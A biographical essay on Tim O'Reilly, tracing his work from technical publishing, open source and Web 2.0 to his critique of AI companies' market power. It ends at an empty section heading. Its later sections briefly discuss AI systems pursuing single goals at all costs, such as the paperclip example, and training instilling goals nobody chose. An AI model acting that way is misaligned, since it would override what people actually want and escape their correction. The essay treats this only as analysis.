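# Tim O'Reilly: from technical publisher to critic of AI market power

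## Technical publishing, the early web and open source, 1978–2002

Tim O'Reilly, born in Cork, Ireland, in 1954, is an Irish-American publisher, conference organiser and investor. In 1978 he founded the company that is now O'Reilly Media, and many programmers learned their trade from its manuals. He helped establish two terms that the computer industry still uses: "open source", for software whose source code anyone may read, change and redistribute, and "Web 2.0", for web services that run as platforms and improve as more people use them. Since 2024 he has directed the AI Disclosures Project with the economist Ilan Strauss. His views on AI draw attention because he promoted the internet industry for decades before he became one of its critics. By 2020 he was describing the failures of corporate governance at companies like Google and Facebook as a sign of trouble to come with more powerful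 AI. He now treats the commercial incentives and market power of AI companies as a main danger.

### From manuals to the web

The business began as a consultancy that wrote manuals for technology firms along Route 128, the highway around Boston. In O'Reilly & Associates' *Reflections on Our First 25 Years*, O'Reilly recalled a small group of recent liberal arts graduates who learned the work by sitting with programmers and system administrators. The firm moved into publishing gradually. O'Reilly explained in *History & Company Overview from President Tim O'Reilly* that in 1984 he started keeping the rights to manuals he wrote for vendors of Unix, an operating system that many manufacturers offered. This let him license one manual to several vendors. When consulting work dried up in the second half of 1985, the firm tried selling some of the material as books called Nutshell Handbooks, which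 averaged 70 pages.

The first two titles were *Learning the UNIX Operating System* and *Reading and Writing Termcap Entries*. In O'Reilly & Associates' *Ten Years as a Publisher* (1997), O'Reilly recalled that the firm took 100 stapled copies of each, in plain brown covers, to a trade show in New York. They most likely date from 1985. O'Reilly's *About* page gives 1984 as the start of publishing, but that is the year the firm began to keep its rights. *Ten Years as a Publisher*, dated January 1997, puts the sale ten years before "this past October", which would mean 1986. But it also gives the time since the firm's founding as almost eighteen years, which suggests that O'Reilly wrote it about a year before that date and that the sale was in 1985.

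Books remained a sideline until January 1988, when the firm showed drafts of its manuals for programmers of the X Window System, which draws windows on Unix screens, at a conference at MIT and attendees mobbed the staff. O'Reilly chose subjects by looking for useful software that nobody had explained, and much of it was free. This gave him a financial stake in the free software he later promoted. In 1998 he estimated that as much as two-thirds of his publishing revenue came from documenting freely available programs, according to Internet News' *Open Minds Meet at Freeware Summit* (1998).

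Following the same rule, he turned to the internet early. In 1992 he published Ed Krol's *The Whole Internet User's Guide & Catalog*, which his company calls the first popular book about the internet, when the web had fewer than 200 sites. A year later the firm put the catalogue part of the book online as the Global Network Navigator (GNN), a page of reviews and articles with links to the services they described. The staff had to search hard to find 300 websites to list. O'Reilly Media's *Official Bio* describes GNN as the first web portal and dates its sale to America Online (AOL) to 1995. O'Reilly also says it was the first site funded by advertising. These firsts are the company's own claims. If the advertising claim is right, his firm pioneered the business model he later blamed for much of what went wrong with platforms.

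DocBook, a less famous project of those years, shows more of how O'Reilly thinks. Computer makers wanted his manuals on screen, each in its own format. To avoid maintaining a version for every vendor, he joined several of them in 1991 in a group that produced DocBook, a common format for technical documents. Publishers could supply the text once, and each vendor could display it with its own proprietary tools. O'Reilly didn't object to those tools, but he wanted the format the companies shared to be common property, and he has argued for similar arrangements ever since.

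### The NT Workstation protest

His first public fight with a dominant company was over such a common layer. A protocol is a published set of rules that lets independently built systems exchange information, and the internet runs on a family of protocols called TCP/IP. By 1996 O'Reilly & Associates was selling WebSite, a web server (the program that sends pages to a visitor's browser) for Microsoft's Windows NT. Microsoft sold NT in two versions, NT Server, which included Microsoft's own web server, and NT Workstation, which did not. Server cost about $1,000 and Workstation $290, according to Tech Monitor. O'Reilly advertised the cheaper option of buying Workstation and adding WebSite.

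In *NT Workstation 4.0 Threatens Web Development* (1996), O'Reilly warned that the next version of Microsoft's Windows NT Workstation would let no more than ten internet addresses contact a web server in any ten-minute period, too few for any public website. Microsoft argued that web serving needed the performance and resources of NT Server. Andrew Schulman, a former O'Reilly editor, and Mark Russinovich examined the two products and found the same program code in both; changing a few configuration entries turned Workstation into Server.

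O'Reilly wrote to his customers, to Bill Gates and to the US Justice Department, and Route Fifty's *Mighty Microsoft limits access on NT Workstations upgrade* (1996) reported that he was urging others to write too. Within days Microsoft said it would remove the limit from the software, but it kept the limit in the licence. O'Reilly pointed this out to the press on 1 August, in *MS NT Workstation 4.0 Maintaining Limitations* (1996), and called the reversal only a "strategic retreat". One trade editor credited him with the change, but O'Reilly (1997) thought this a little overstated because plenty of other people were angry too.

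O'Reilly was a competitor with a product to protect, as he acknowledged when he retold the story in Salon's *How the Web was almost won* (1999), but that doesn't change the finding about the code. He also conceded that Microsoft had every right to sell two versions at two prices. He objected to Microsoft using its licence to control what people did with TCP/IP, which it had neither developed nor owned. If one company came to dictate the web's protocols, developers would face lock-in, where leaving a product or platform is so difficult or expensive that users stay.

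Whether Microsoft would have got that far is conjecture. In October 1999 its web server held 25 percent of the market, while Apache, which volunteers wrote and gave away, held 54 percent. O'Reilly thought Apache had saved the web's open standards, and that without it the government's antitrust case might have come too late. At this stage, then, his main remedy for market power was software that nobody could monopolise, and he saw regulation as a backup.

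### Naming open source

Apache belonged to a large body of such software that had no agreed name. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into a program it can run. Most companies sold only the translated version, so customers could use a program but had no practical way to see how it worked or to change it. Since 1983 the programmer Richard Stallman had campaigned for what he called free software, which users may run, study, change and redistribute, with or without their changes. "Free" referred to freedom, though newcomers tended to think it meant free of charge. Stallman's GNU General Public License (GPL) requires works derived from a GPL program to carry the same licence.

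In January 1998 Netscape announced that it would release the source code of its browser, and supporters of free software saw a chance to win over business. Christine Peterson, then executive director of the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, thought of the term "open source" in early February, as Peterson (2018) recounted in *How I coined the term 'open source'*. Many accounts wrongly credit O'Reilly with coining it. A colleague of hers slipped the term into the conversation at a strategy meeting on 5 February, and others there began using it. O'Reilly is not on her list of those present. The Open Source Initiative (2006), which keeps the official definition, dates the meeting to 3 February but also credits Peterson.

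Peterson may not have been the first to combine the words "open source". Readers of her article pointed to a 1996 announcement in which the company Caldera used the phrase "open source code". A release from O'Reilly's company, carried by Linux Today, credited the term to the programmer Eric Raymond. The introduction to *Open Sources*, a collection O'Reilly's firm published in 1999, puts O'Reilly and Raymond at a meeting of free-software leaders in the spring of 1997. If that is meant to be the naming meeting, the year is probably wrong, because the naming meeting was held in 1998 in response to Netscape's announcement. Peterson's account is the most detailed, and it gives O'Reilly a substantial part. His company was using the term by late February, he promoted it to business while Raymond promoted it to the press, and she gives the two of them "the big credit for persuading the community".

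His largest contribution was a meeting in Palo Alto on 7 April 1998, which he had announced as the "Freeware Summit". The fifteen names in O'Reilly & Associates' *Open Source Pioneers Meet in Historic Summit* (1998) include

- Linus Torvalds, creator of the Linux operating system;
- Larry Wall, Guido van Rossum and John Ousterhout, creators of the programming languages Perl, Python and Tcl;
- Brian Behlendorf of Apache;
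- Paul Vixie and Eric Allman, whose programs handled much of the internet's addressing and email;
- Phil Zimmermann, author of the encryption program PGP;
- two Netscape developers, and Raymond.

Stallman is not on the list. Many of the guests had never met in person. They spent the day discussing what worked and what didn't, and above all how to earn a living from programs without closing the source code. Then O'Reilly sat them behind a long table in front of 20 to 30 reporters.

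The vote on the name was closer than the popular account suggests. Raymond wrote in *Open Source Summit* that the group voted and agreed on "Open Source", but van Rossum (1998), in *Open Source Summit Trip Report*, recorded a straw poll that ended in a tie between "open source" and "sourceware". The official press release recommends both terms, which supports van Rossum's account. Publicity, which O'Reilly handled, probably did more than the vote to settle the name.

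O'Reilly had studied classics at Harvard, and from his teens he had followed general semantics, Alfred Korzybski's teaching about how language shapes perception. Both led him to believe that names shape what people see, so the new name, "open source", mattered to him. He argued that the internet already ran on this kind of software, and that executives hadn't noticed because nobody had put it all under one heading.

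In *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software*, Stallman rejects the term "open source" because it describes nearly the same programs as "free software" but drops the reason for them, which is users' rights. Open source is instead promoted as a way to get better software. He argues that people who come for quality will leave when a proprietary product works better, because nobody has taught them to value the freedom. He adds that the term suggests only that one can look at the code, a much weaker condition than the official definition. The summit's press release supports this last point, since it defined open source as software whose source code is available for users to customise or extend, and left out the right to redistribute.

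Supporters of the new name defended it on practical grounds. Peterson wanted to stop newcomers from thinking about price, and Raymond wanted to persuade companies by appealing to their self-interest. O'Reilly went further and disputed the ethics. In the annotated archive *Open Source Software* he quotes his 1998 view that freed software is a gift and not the result of an obligation. In 2001 he said the most basic freedom was to offer one's work on any terms one chooses, which others may accept or refuse. Kuhn and Stallman answered in *Freedom or Power?* that a decision which mainly affects other people is an exercise of power. Raymond replied, in a text that LWN published, that by this test Kuhn and Stallman wanted power too, over which licences developers may use.

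Raymond's point is fair but incomplete, because O'Reilly's position depends on users being able to refuse a product, and they often can't refuse a dominant one. O'Reilly partly recognized this in 2002, when he wrote that "customer lock-in, not the GPL, is the real enemy of business." His later criticism of platforms, whose owners set terms for everyone who depends on them, is closer to Kuhn and Stallman's position in this exchange than to his own.

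### Infoware

The idea of "infoware" led O'Reilly from open source to platforms. He first presented it in a talk in 1997 and wrote it up as *Hardware, Software, and Infoware* (1999). His opening example was some friends who owned no computer and were thinking of getting one to use Amazon. They didn't talk about using the web or the internet. A website had become the application that people bought a computer to use.

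He wrote that ordinary software puts a little information into a lot of software, while infoware puts a little software into a lot of information. His main example is Amazon. Buying a book there is trivial, but the site is useful because its hourly sales rankings and its customers' ratings and comments help people choose. The software behind such a site could be cheap and ordinary, and much of it was open source.

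O'Reilly based his explanation on the computer industry's history. When IBM dominated computing, hardware was the valuable part. The personal computer turned hardware into a commodity, a standard good that many firms can supply at low prices, and the profits moved to software and to Microsoft. IBM let this happen because it still thought of hardware as the business. O'Reilly expected open source to turn software into a commodity in turn, and the value to move to the data and services that companies built on top. He quoted Bob Young of Red Hat, a Linux distributor, who hoped to shrink the dollar value of the operating-system market rather than take the market from Microsoft.

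O'Reilly's argument also rested on how easy it was to start publishing on the web. A company that wanted to publish on the Microsoft Network had to apply for approval, use Microsoft's tools and pay, while an amateur could publish on the web by saving somebody else's page, looking at how it worked and changing it. By 2001 he was using the term "architecture of participation" for systems designed to make it easy for outsiders to contribute.

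The essay's evidence is thin. It offers one historical parallel and a handful of websites, and O'Reilly admitted that Amazon and Yahoo were still tiny beside Microsoft. Its forecast of "a radical reshaping" of the industry within five to ten years was very good. But in 1999 he missed an obvious risk, that if value moves to the company that holds the data, that company may become as hard to leave as Microsoft was. A rival could copy Amazon's software tools but not its years of customer reviews. O'Reilly's stated worry was instead that open-source developers would fail to find a business model and somebody else would take the opportunity.

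He came close to identifying the problem that summer in Berlin, in an exchange with Stallman that he kept in his archive. Stallman held that free software concerns the programs on one's own computer, so the issue doesn't arise for a program that runs on Amazon's machines. O'Reilly asked what happens when Yahoo's maps give the wrong directions and users can't fix them. His own firm supplied Amazon with data about its books. When Amazon got the data wrong, he could only send an email and wait, and a licence guaranteeing access to source code wouldn't have helped.

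He responded by widening the term. In *Lessons from Open-Source Software Development* (1999), he described open source as a tradition of open standards, shared code and collaboration, and in a speech in 2000 he counted Amazon's user reviews as part of the same movement. Stallman complains that stretching the term this way reduces its meaning to "participatory". His complaint is persuasive here because Amazon's customers could write reviews but had no say in what Amazon did with them.

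### The one-click patent and the crash

O'Reilly next campaigned against Amazon's patent on "1-Click" ordering, which lets a returning customer buy with a single click. Amazon had sued the bookseller Barnes & Noble for infringing it. O'Reilly had been pressing Amazon privately since January 2000, and his public protest began that February, though some accounts place it in 2001. In O'Reilly (2000) he remembered publishing his open letter to Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, at about six in the evening on 29 February, but the email announcing it, *Publisher speaks out against Amazon patents* (2000), is time-stamped just after six on the 28th.

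The letter mainly appealed to reciprocity, arguing that Amazon had grown rich on technologies that spread because Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, and other early developers had not used patents to restrict others, as Amazon was now doing. Ten thousand people signed within three days, according to O'Reilly's archive page, or four, according to his official biography. This time O'Reilly had business interests on both sides. Amazon was one of his largest customers, but the people who bought his books there were mostly software developers, many of whom disliked software patents. He admitted that Amazon wasn't the worst offender, but he chose it because he thought Bezos would listen.

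Bezos telephoned after a day and a half. In *An Open Letter From Jeff Bezos On The Subject of Patents*, he thanked O'Reilly for three long conversations. O'Reilly reported in *The Internet Patent Land Grab* that Bezos then proposed a database of earlier inventions, a period for public objections to new patents, and a shorter patent term. Both men lobbied in Washington for reform. In *Letter from RMS to Tim O'Reilly*, Stallman (2000) congratulated O'Reilly but noted that people had been proposing shorter software patents for a decade and that a law was "far from imminent".

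The patent survived. O'Reilly backed a public search for prior art, or evidence that somebody had the idea earlier. The results came out in March 2001, which may be the source of the wrong date. The search had no winner. *Tim O'Reilly's Open Letter* (Webster, 2001) relayed the verdict that the submissions might narrow the patent but did not look able to "knock out" the claim. O'Reilly, quoted by JT Smith, now accepted that Bezos's claim to have innovated "had some merit". He had got a hearing and a public commitment from Amazon, much as he had got a partial retreat from Microsoft in 1996, but both companies kept the legal rights he had objected to.

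O'Reilly declined to sell his company at the peak of the dot-com boom, when, according to the interviewer in Linux Journal's *A Talk with Tim O'Reilly*, firms with a small fraction of its revenue were selling for more than a billion dollars. After the crash of 2000, book sales fell and he laid off about seventy people, roughly a quarter of the staff. In Publishers Weekly's *O'Reilly Marks 25 Years, Looks to Tech Future* (2003), he said that sales had stayed flat while the market for computer books shrank, and that he thought the market had hit bottom. He said the firm had got by because it could still find new technologies to publish books about.

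## Web 2.0, Foo Camp and venture investing, 2003–2016

O'Reilly had always found subjects for books by watching what skilled programmers did in their own time. With book sales flat after the crash, he took the same approach to running a blog, more conferences and a venture fund. It also helped him describe early, in 2004 and 2005, how internet companies would lock in their users.

### Watching the alpha geeks

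"Alpha geeks" was his name for people who explore new technology for fun, well before companies sell it. He assumed that what they built for themselves would show, some years ahead, what everybody else would want. He reported on them in conference talks called "The O'Reilly Radar". The technologist Phil Windley took notes on the talk of April 2003, *The O'Reilly Radar*, and they list nine tests that O'Reilly applied to a candidate:

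- the technology is disruptive;
- people are taking it up faster and faster;
- it belongs to a long-term trend;
- support for it comes from the grass roots;
- it inspires passion;
- it has a deeper social side;
- people really need information about it;
- some people work with it professionally;
- businesses could grow up around it.

The last three describe a market for books and conferences as much as a technology, as one would expect from a publisher. None of the nine concerns who will control the technology once it has spread. The method's record is also hard to judge, because the company's usual list of successes (the internet, open source, do-it-yourself hardware, Web 2.0) leaves out whatever O'Reilly backed that failed.

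O'Reilly used the same contacts in several businesses. The O'Reilly Radar blog, which he said "watches the alpha geeks", publicised a trend, and a conference gathered the people working on it. From 2007 a fund could also buy shares in their companies. O'Reilly (2007) said in the fund's press release that "we can now invest more directly in the opportunities we uncover." Do-it-yourself hardware followed this path from publicity to investment. O'Reilly's company launched *Make* magazine in 2005 and the first Maker Faire in 2006, which drew some 22,000 people, and the fund's first investments included Instructables, a website where hobbyists share their projects. O'Reilly therefore often stood to gain if people believed his claims about which technologies would become important.

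### Foo Camp

Foo Camp (for "Friends of O'Reilly") was the least commercial part of this system. The crash had left the company with unused offices in Sebastopol, an hour north of San Francisco, and in October 2003 about 200 guests slept in them or pitched tents outside. Coffee (2003) reported in *Inside Foo Camp* on seminars that ran until two in the morning. Nobody had drawn up a programme. David Weinberger wrote in KMWorld's *All hail Foo* that at the second camp anyone with something to talk about took a felt-tipped marker and signed up for a session. One guest there showed a home-made device that read the magnetic stripes on the others' credit cards. At the first camp, a group had taken a rented Prius apart.

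The empty schedule was useful to O'Reilly. In a 2007 interview that he excerpted in *O'Reilly Media's History, Business Model, and Values*, he described inviting people who were "innovating from the edge" and watching which talks they put up on the whiteboards.

Some sessions at the first camp anticipated O'Reilly's later concerns. Coffee and Esther Dyson, a former chair of the body that oversees internet names, compared "real search" with "faux search". Coffee's example of real search was Google, while faux search was a shop's search box that leads customers to whatever the shop is promoting that day. O'Reilly later accused Google and Amazon of something similar, which he called algorithmic attention rents. Paul Vixie, a guest at the 1998 summit, talked about Verisign, which ran the .com and .net registries and had begun sending people who mistyped an address to its own page. Vixie had changed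 his widely used addressing software to block this, because somebody else would have done it if he hadn't.

The main complaint about Foo Camp was that it was invitation-only. Weinberger wrote that this hurt some people and made the mix of guests "completely O'Reilly-centric", and he counted about nine men to each woman. He still defended the limit because a much larger camp would lose its intimacy. The invitations also make the camp less useful for finding trends, because guests picked by O'Reilly will partly share his interests, though he did ask them to nominate newcomers. In 2005 a former guest helped start BarCamp, a similar event open to anyone.

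Foo Camp outlasted most of O'Reilly's other events. The AI Disclosures Project's *Open, Participatory, Governable AI Markets* lists a Foo Camp for 26–28 June 2026 at Lighthaven in Berkeley, but whether it took place is unconfirmed.

### From open source to data lock-in

O'Reilly developed his earlier idea of infoware into a larger argument in "Open Source Paradigm Shift". He dates the essay to June 2004 and traces it to a talk he first gave in May 2003. In the essay, he returns to his IBM parallel and compares open-source developers to IBM, because they had changed the industry's rules and others might collect the benefits.

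O'Reilly asked audiences of computer professionals two questions, which the blogger Darren Barefoot quoted in *O'Reilly on the Open Source Paradigm Shift* (2004). Between 20 and 80 percent raised their hands when he asked who used Linux, and everyone did when he asked who used Google. Google ran on about 100,000 Linux servers, so everyone in the room was using Linux. Those who hadn't raised their hands for Linux were thinking only of the software on their own machines.

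Open source had therefore succeeded without giving most users the freedoms it was supposed to bring. *ETCon 2004* (2004), Windley's notes on a keynote that February, records O'Reilly's point that services such as eBay and Amazon ran on open source software but were not open source themselves. The GPL requires a company to share its source code only when it distributes copies of a program, and a web service runs the program on the company's own machines.

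At his open-source convention in July 2004, O'Reilly said that open and free software does not guarantee freedom when applications depend more on network effects and data lock-in than on secret code, as Galli (2004) reported in *OReilly*. A network effect means that a service becomes more useful as more people use it, which makes it harder for them to leave. O'Reilly's argument was a better answer to Stallman than the one he had given in Berlin in 1999. A year later he was comparing Amazon and eBay with Microsoft. According to Windley's notes in *O'Reilly Radar (OSCON 2005)*, he also asked whether the world would need a "Free Data Foundation" by 2010, a name modelled on Stallman's Free Software Foundation.

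### What Is Web 2.0

These ideas became famous as "Web 2.0", a term O'Reilly did not invent. Darcy DiNucci, an information architecture consultant, used it in January 1999 to describe a web that would spread from computers to televisions, car dashboards and phones. Dale Dougherty, a vice president at O'Reilly's company, brought it up in a different sense during a planning session with MediaLive International, an events firm. He had noticed that the companies that survived the crash seemed to have things in common. O'Reilly, the journalist John Battelle and MediaLive held the first Web 2.0 Conference in October 2004.

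The term became popular as the title of a conference, and many people dismissed it as marketing. Berners-Lee called it jargon. In *What Is Web 2.0* (2005), O'Reilly tried to explain what the term meant, in an argument with three main steps.

O'Reilly's first point was that the web had become the platform on which people run applications, as Windows had been. Netscape had tried to profit in the old way, by using its control of the browser to sell expensive server software, and failed when browsers and servers both became commodities. Google never sold its software, but ran it as a service that it improved continuously. O'Reilly thought Microsoft's kind of power would be hard to repeat on the web, because nobody owned the web's protocols and a company can lock users in through software only if it controls both ends of the connection.

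O'Reilly argued that when software no longer gives a company its advantage, the architecture of participation does. In *The Architecture of Participation* (2004), he had credited Lawrence Lessig's book on how computer code regulates behaviour with showing why a system's design matters. *What Is Web 2.0* borrows the programmer Dan Bricklin's three ways of building a large database. A company can pay people to do it, as Yahoo did for its directory, or it can ask for volunteers. The third way is that of Napster, the music-sharing service, which set its program to share whatever a user downloaded, so the collection grew without anybody deciding to help. O'Reilly thought this way the most important because only a few users will ever contribute deliberately, and he advised companies to gather data as a side effect of ordinary use.

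O'Reilly called data "the next Intel Inside", after the chipmaker whose processors most computer makers had to buy. His best evidence was a comparison of MapQuest with Amazon. MapQuest pioneered online maps in 1995 with data licensed from others, and Yahoo, Microsoft and Google entered the market by licensing the same data. Amazon also began with somebody else's data, a catalogue from the book registry R.R. Bowker, but it added covers, tables of contents and customer reviews. After ten years it had replaced Bowker as the main source of information about books. O'Reilly concluded that "network effects from user contributions are the key to market dominance".

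O'Reilly saw some of the danger in companies' control over data. Amazon already claimed rights over reviews but did little to enforce them. Once companies realised that "control over data may be their chief source of competitive advantage", he wrote, "we may see heightened attempts at control." He predicted that proprietary databases would provoke a "Free Data movement" within a decade, much as proprietary software had provoked Stallman's free software movement.

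But the essay was also a guide for companies, and it recommended what it warned about. One of its closing rules told them to "seek to own a unique, hard-to-recreate source of data," and another told them to cooperate and let others reuse their data. O'Reilly didn't explain why a company that had followed the first rule would keep following the second. He seems to have thought that openness would remain good business because the web rewarded it. He also praised Google's text advertisements as unobtrusive and friendly to consumers, and called real-time monitoring of users' behaviour a core skill. Both later became central to the case that critics, including O'Reilly himself, made against platforms.

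The essay's evidence is a set of well-chosen examples, mostly companies that were doing well in 2005. Some of its pairs of old and new companies look odd now. It lists Akamai, which speeds up the delivery of web pages and is still a large business, as old, and Napster, which had already shut down for legal reasons, as new. Its prediction about data held up much better than its prediction about platforms. Apple opened its App Store in 2008 and showed that a company could control both ends by deciding which programs its phones would run.

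By 2008 O'Reilly was less confident that companies would behave well. According to O'Reilly Media, before that year's financial crash he compared Web 2.0 with Wall Street, where banks had begun trading against their own customers. He urged web companies to "create more value than you capture." He had identified much the same problem as in his later work on AI, but his remedy was still to appeal to companies' better judgement.

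### O'Reilly AlphaTech Ventures

While giving this advice, O'Reilly was also investing in companies that might follow it. His best-known early investment came in 1999, before his venture fund existed, when an internal arm of his company, O'Reilly Ventures, put money into Pyra Labs, the maker of Blogger. Evan Williams, a former O'Reilly employee, had co-founded Pyra. In 2003 O'Reilly and his colleague Mark Jacobsen helped Williams negotiate Pyra's sale to Google, two years before *What Is Web 2.0* presented Google as the model of the new web.

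O'Reilly AlphaTech Ventures (OATV) was a separate firm that also raised money from outside investors. O'Reilly started it with Jacobsen, who had managed the company's investments for nine years, and Bryce Roberts, a venture capitalist who had co-founded the Open Source Business Conference. O'Reilly's *Bryce Roberts* dates the founding to 2005, but O'Reilly's official biography dates it to 2006. Jacobsen and Roberts ran the firm as managing directors, and O'Reilly and his company served as a general partner. The first fund closed in February 2007 at $51 million. Primack's *foursquare backer has a new fund* (2010) reported a second fund of $60 million, and Fortune's *O'Reilly AlphaTech closes third venture fund* (2012) reported a third of $85 million. Each exceeded its target by $10 million.

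OATV usually led a start-up's first substantial round, with $1 million to $2 million. Besides Instructables, its early investments were Chumby, a hackable wireless gadget, and Wesabe, which helped people understand their spending. It later backed

- Foursquare, an app for sharing one's location;
- Bitly, which shortens web addresses;
- Codecademy, which teaches programming;
- OpenX, a server for online advertising.

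Concur bought the travel organiser TripIt, one of OATV's companies, for $120 million, and Autodesk bought another, Instructables. Unusually for a venture firm, OATV also kept its failed investments, including Wesabe, on its website, with a short account of why each idea had not worked.

Roberts also founded Indie.vc, which StartupIntros' *Oreilly AlphaTech Ventures* describes as a model for companies that want to grow from their own revenue instead of seeking a quick sale or stock listing. The model fits O'Reilly's own experience of building his company without venture capital. OATV may no longer be investing. PipelineRoad's *Oreilly AlphaTech Ventures*, a database entry that counts 137 investments, dates the latest to 2022, but such databases miss deals, so there may have been later ones.

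### Government as a platform

From 2009 O'Reilly applied the lessons of Web 2.0 to government. His essay "Government as a Platform" starts from the political scientist Donald Kettl's picture of government as a vending machine, in which citizens put in taxes, get out services, and can only shake the machine if they are unhappy with the result. O'Reilly wanted government to supply basic infrastructure and data on which citizens and companies could build their own services. His examples included GPS, which the US military built and the government opened to civilian use, and the iPhone, despite Apple's control over it.

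He promoted this idea as he had the earlier ones. His company's Gov 2.0 Summit in 2009 brought officials together with technology executives. He joined the board of Code for America, a non-profit that sends programmers and designers to work with governments, and in 2014 he helped launch a venture fund for start-ups that sell to governments.

"Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation" (2013) went further. O'Reilly observed that email providers fight spam, and Google fights attempts to manipulate its search results, by adjusting their rules all the time, while governments write detailed rules and seldom check whether they work. He thought that good regulation needs

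1. a clear understanding of the outcome people want;
2. real-time measurement of whether they are getting it;
3. rules that adjust as new data arrives;
4. a periodic, deeper review of whether the rules themselves are right.

Laws would still set the goals, rights and limits. O'Reilly cited car services such as Uber, whose passengers rate their drivers after each trip. He argued that these ratings removed bad drivers more effectively than taxi licensing did.

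The writer Evgeny Morozov attacked the whole programme in "The Meme Hustler", published in *The Baffler* in 2013. He argued that O'Reilly's real product was language, and that his terms repeatedly removed the politics from political ideas. "Open source" had replaced a debate about users' freedom with one about efficiency. "Open government" had once meant that citizens could hold officials to account, but O'Reilly used it to mean releasing data that companies could use, such as bus timetables, which a government can publish while still hiding its misconduct.

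Much of Morozov's criticism is fair, and the part about open source repeats Stallman's complaint. But Morozov makes O'Reilly sound more like a pure salesman than the record supports. In 2004 O'Reilly told open-source developers that their software did not guarantee freedom, which someone interested only in selling Web 2.0 would be unlikely to say.

Morozov made a stronger argument against algorithmic regulation in the *Guardian* in 2014, saying that it manages the effects of social problems and leaves their causes alone. An Italian system that compared people's spending with their declared income, for instance, could catch small tax evaders but did nothing about the rich who kept their money offshore. He also objected that O'Reilly took regulation's goals for granted, when politics is largely a dispute about goals.

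O'Reilly's essay has a partial answer, since it leaves goals to the law. This works for spam, because almost everyone who uses email wants less of it. It works less well for taxis, because passengers' ratings measure what passengers want and leave out drivers' pay and working hours. The company that runs the system chooses what to measure, and O'Reilly largely trusted it to choose well. He had taken Google's search engine as a model of regulation because he assumed that Google wanted what its users wanted, an assumption he later gave up.

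### Leaving daily management

In 2011 O'Reilly handed the running of his company to Laura Baldwin, its chief financial officer, but kept the title of chief executive. *Tim O'Reilly's Key to Creating the Next Big Thing* (2012), an interview in *Wired*, presented him as better known for promoting ideas than for his day job. He had launched many of those ideas at the company's conferences. In March 2020 the company closed its in-person events business for good because of the pandemic, and its conferences are now online. *O'Reilly to Host Third AI Codecon on Software Craftsmanship* (2026) announced a free four-hour event that March on programming with AI, hosted by O'Reilly and Addy Osmani, a director at Google Cloud AI.

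## Platform power and the case for AI disclosure, 2017–2025

By February 2017, when he finished *WTF? What's the Future and Why It's Up to Us*, O'Reilly was less sure that companies like Google wanted what their users wanted. In the book he still admires the big platforms, but he warns that a system can do exactly what people tell it to do and still cause great harm.

### WTF? and the wrong goal

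An optimising algorithm maximises a quantity called its objective function. Facebook's engineers designed its news feed to show people more of what they liked, shared and commented on, hoping to bring friends closer together. The same design favoured hyperpartisan stories and gave spammers and Russian propagandists an opening. In *What'd I miss?*, a look back at 2017, O'Reilly compared such systems to genies who grant badly worded wishes. He worried less about AI getting a mind of its own than about AI without one relentlessly pursuing goals nobody had thought through.

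He made the same claim about the whole economy. In *The Failure of Jensen and Meckling*, a piece adapted from the book, O'Reilly traced the trouble to a 1976 paper in which Michael Jensen and William Meckling pointed out that professional managers may look after themselves instead of the firm's owners. Jensen later proposed paying managers mostly in stock and stock options. O'Reilly argued that this gave companies one overriding goal, a higher share price, and led them to treat workers as a cost to cut. He called that goal a "master algorithm" and described capital markets as "the first rogue AI". In Quartz's *An optimist's guide to a future run by machines*, he suggested a legal cap on how much stock executives may receive.

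O'Reilly's evidence for this is weak. He blames Jensen and Meckling for the opioid epidemic and even for a passenger dragged off a plane, but he doesn't compare companies that pay in stock with companies that don't, or consider other causes of stagnant wages.

O'Reilly had somewhat better evidence that platforms were taking business from the companies that depended on them. Between 2011 and 2016, the share of Google's advertising revenue that came from other companies' sites fell from nearly 30 percent to about 18 percent. Amazon published fifteen of the top twenty Kindle best sellers. The Google figure may only mean that Google's own sites grew faster, but O'Reilly wanted regulators to track such numbers. He was less interested in breaking up the companies. According to his annotated list of essays, *AI, Algorithms, Antitrust, and the Economy*, he urged regulators in 2019 to examine how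 platforms use algorithms and page design to compete with their own suppliers.

### Corporations as "slow AIs"

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, public debate turned to the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (2023), O'Reilly argued that corporations had already shown how hard this is. His argument has five steps:

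1. A powerful system with a single goal may sacrifice everything else to it. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them.
2. Corporations are already systems of this kind. O'Reilly borrows the phrase "slow AIs" from the novelist Charlie Stross, and says their goal is to increase profits and shareholder value.
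3. Executives and directors are supposed to restrain the corporation, but stock options reward them for the same thing that the corporation maximises.
4. Human control therefore often fails. O'Reilly's examples include oil companies that deny climate change and Purdue Pharma, which marketed the opioid OxyContin as non-addictive.
5. Corporations build, own and manage AI systems, so those systems will inherit corporate goals.

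He concluded that there is little hope of building AI that serves human flourishing unless corporate goals change too.

The step about pay is the most original, but Purdue is a poor example of it. One family owned the company and its stock wasn't publicly traded, so its conduct is evidence about the pursuit of profit but very little about stock options. OpenAI is a better test. A non-profit board controlled it, and the independent directors held no shares. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (Tallarita, 2023) drew lessons about AI safety from the affair. The affair partly supports O'Reilly, because employees and investors had a great deal of money at stake, but it also suggests that changing how directors are paid wouldn't be enough.

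In *AI Governance as Corporate Governance*, the legal scholar Paul Weitzel defends the comparison between corporations and AI. He describes corporate governance and AI governance as attempts to make parties with different preferences and information work towards a common goal. He adds that AI governance "won't have a century" to find its answers. This difference is serious because an AI system can act in seconds and run as thousands of copies. In a corporation, employees can refuse an order or leak a document, and a harmful business practice usually takes years to spread.

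The comparison also leaves out part of the alignment problem. O'Reilly's genies and the King Midas of his 2023 essay illustrate the danger of badly worded wishes. Alignment researchers also worry that training may give a system a goal nobody chose, which could happen even in a company with admirable objectives. *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines*, a New Yorker essay, objects more generally that arguments from precedent and analogy assume history is continuous and play down the chance of a real break. O'Reilly gives good reasons to count corporate incentives among the dangers of AI, but his analogy can't show that they matter more than the others.

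O'Reilly proposed, as immediate steps, that developers register all models above a certain level of power and that regulators make current best practices mandatory, with regular disclosures and audits. He had introduced the underlying idea in April 2023, in *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand*. Medieval merchants developed accounting to manage their own trade, and regulators later built on it. O'Reilly wanted AI rules to start the same way, from the measures developers already use to manage their systems.

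### Algorithmic attention rents

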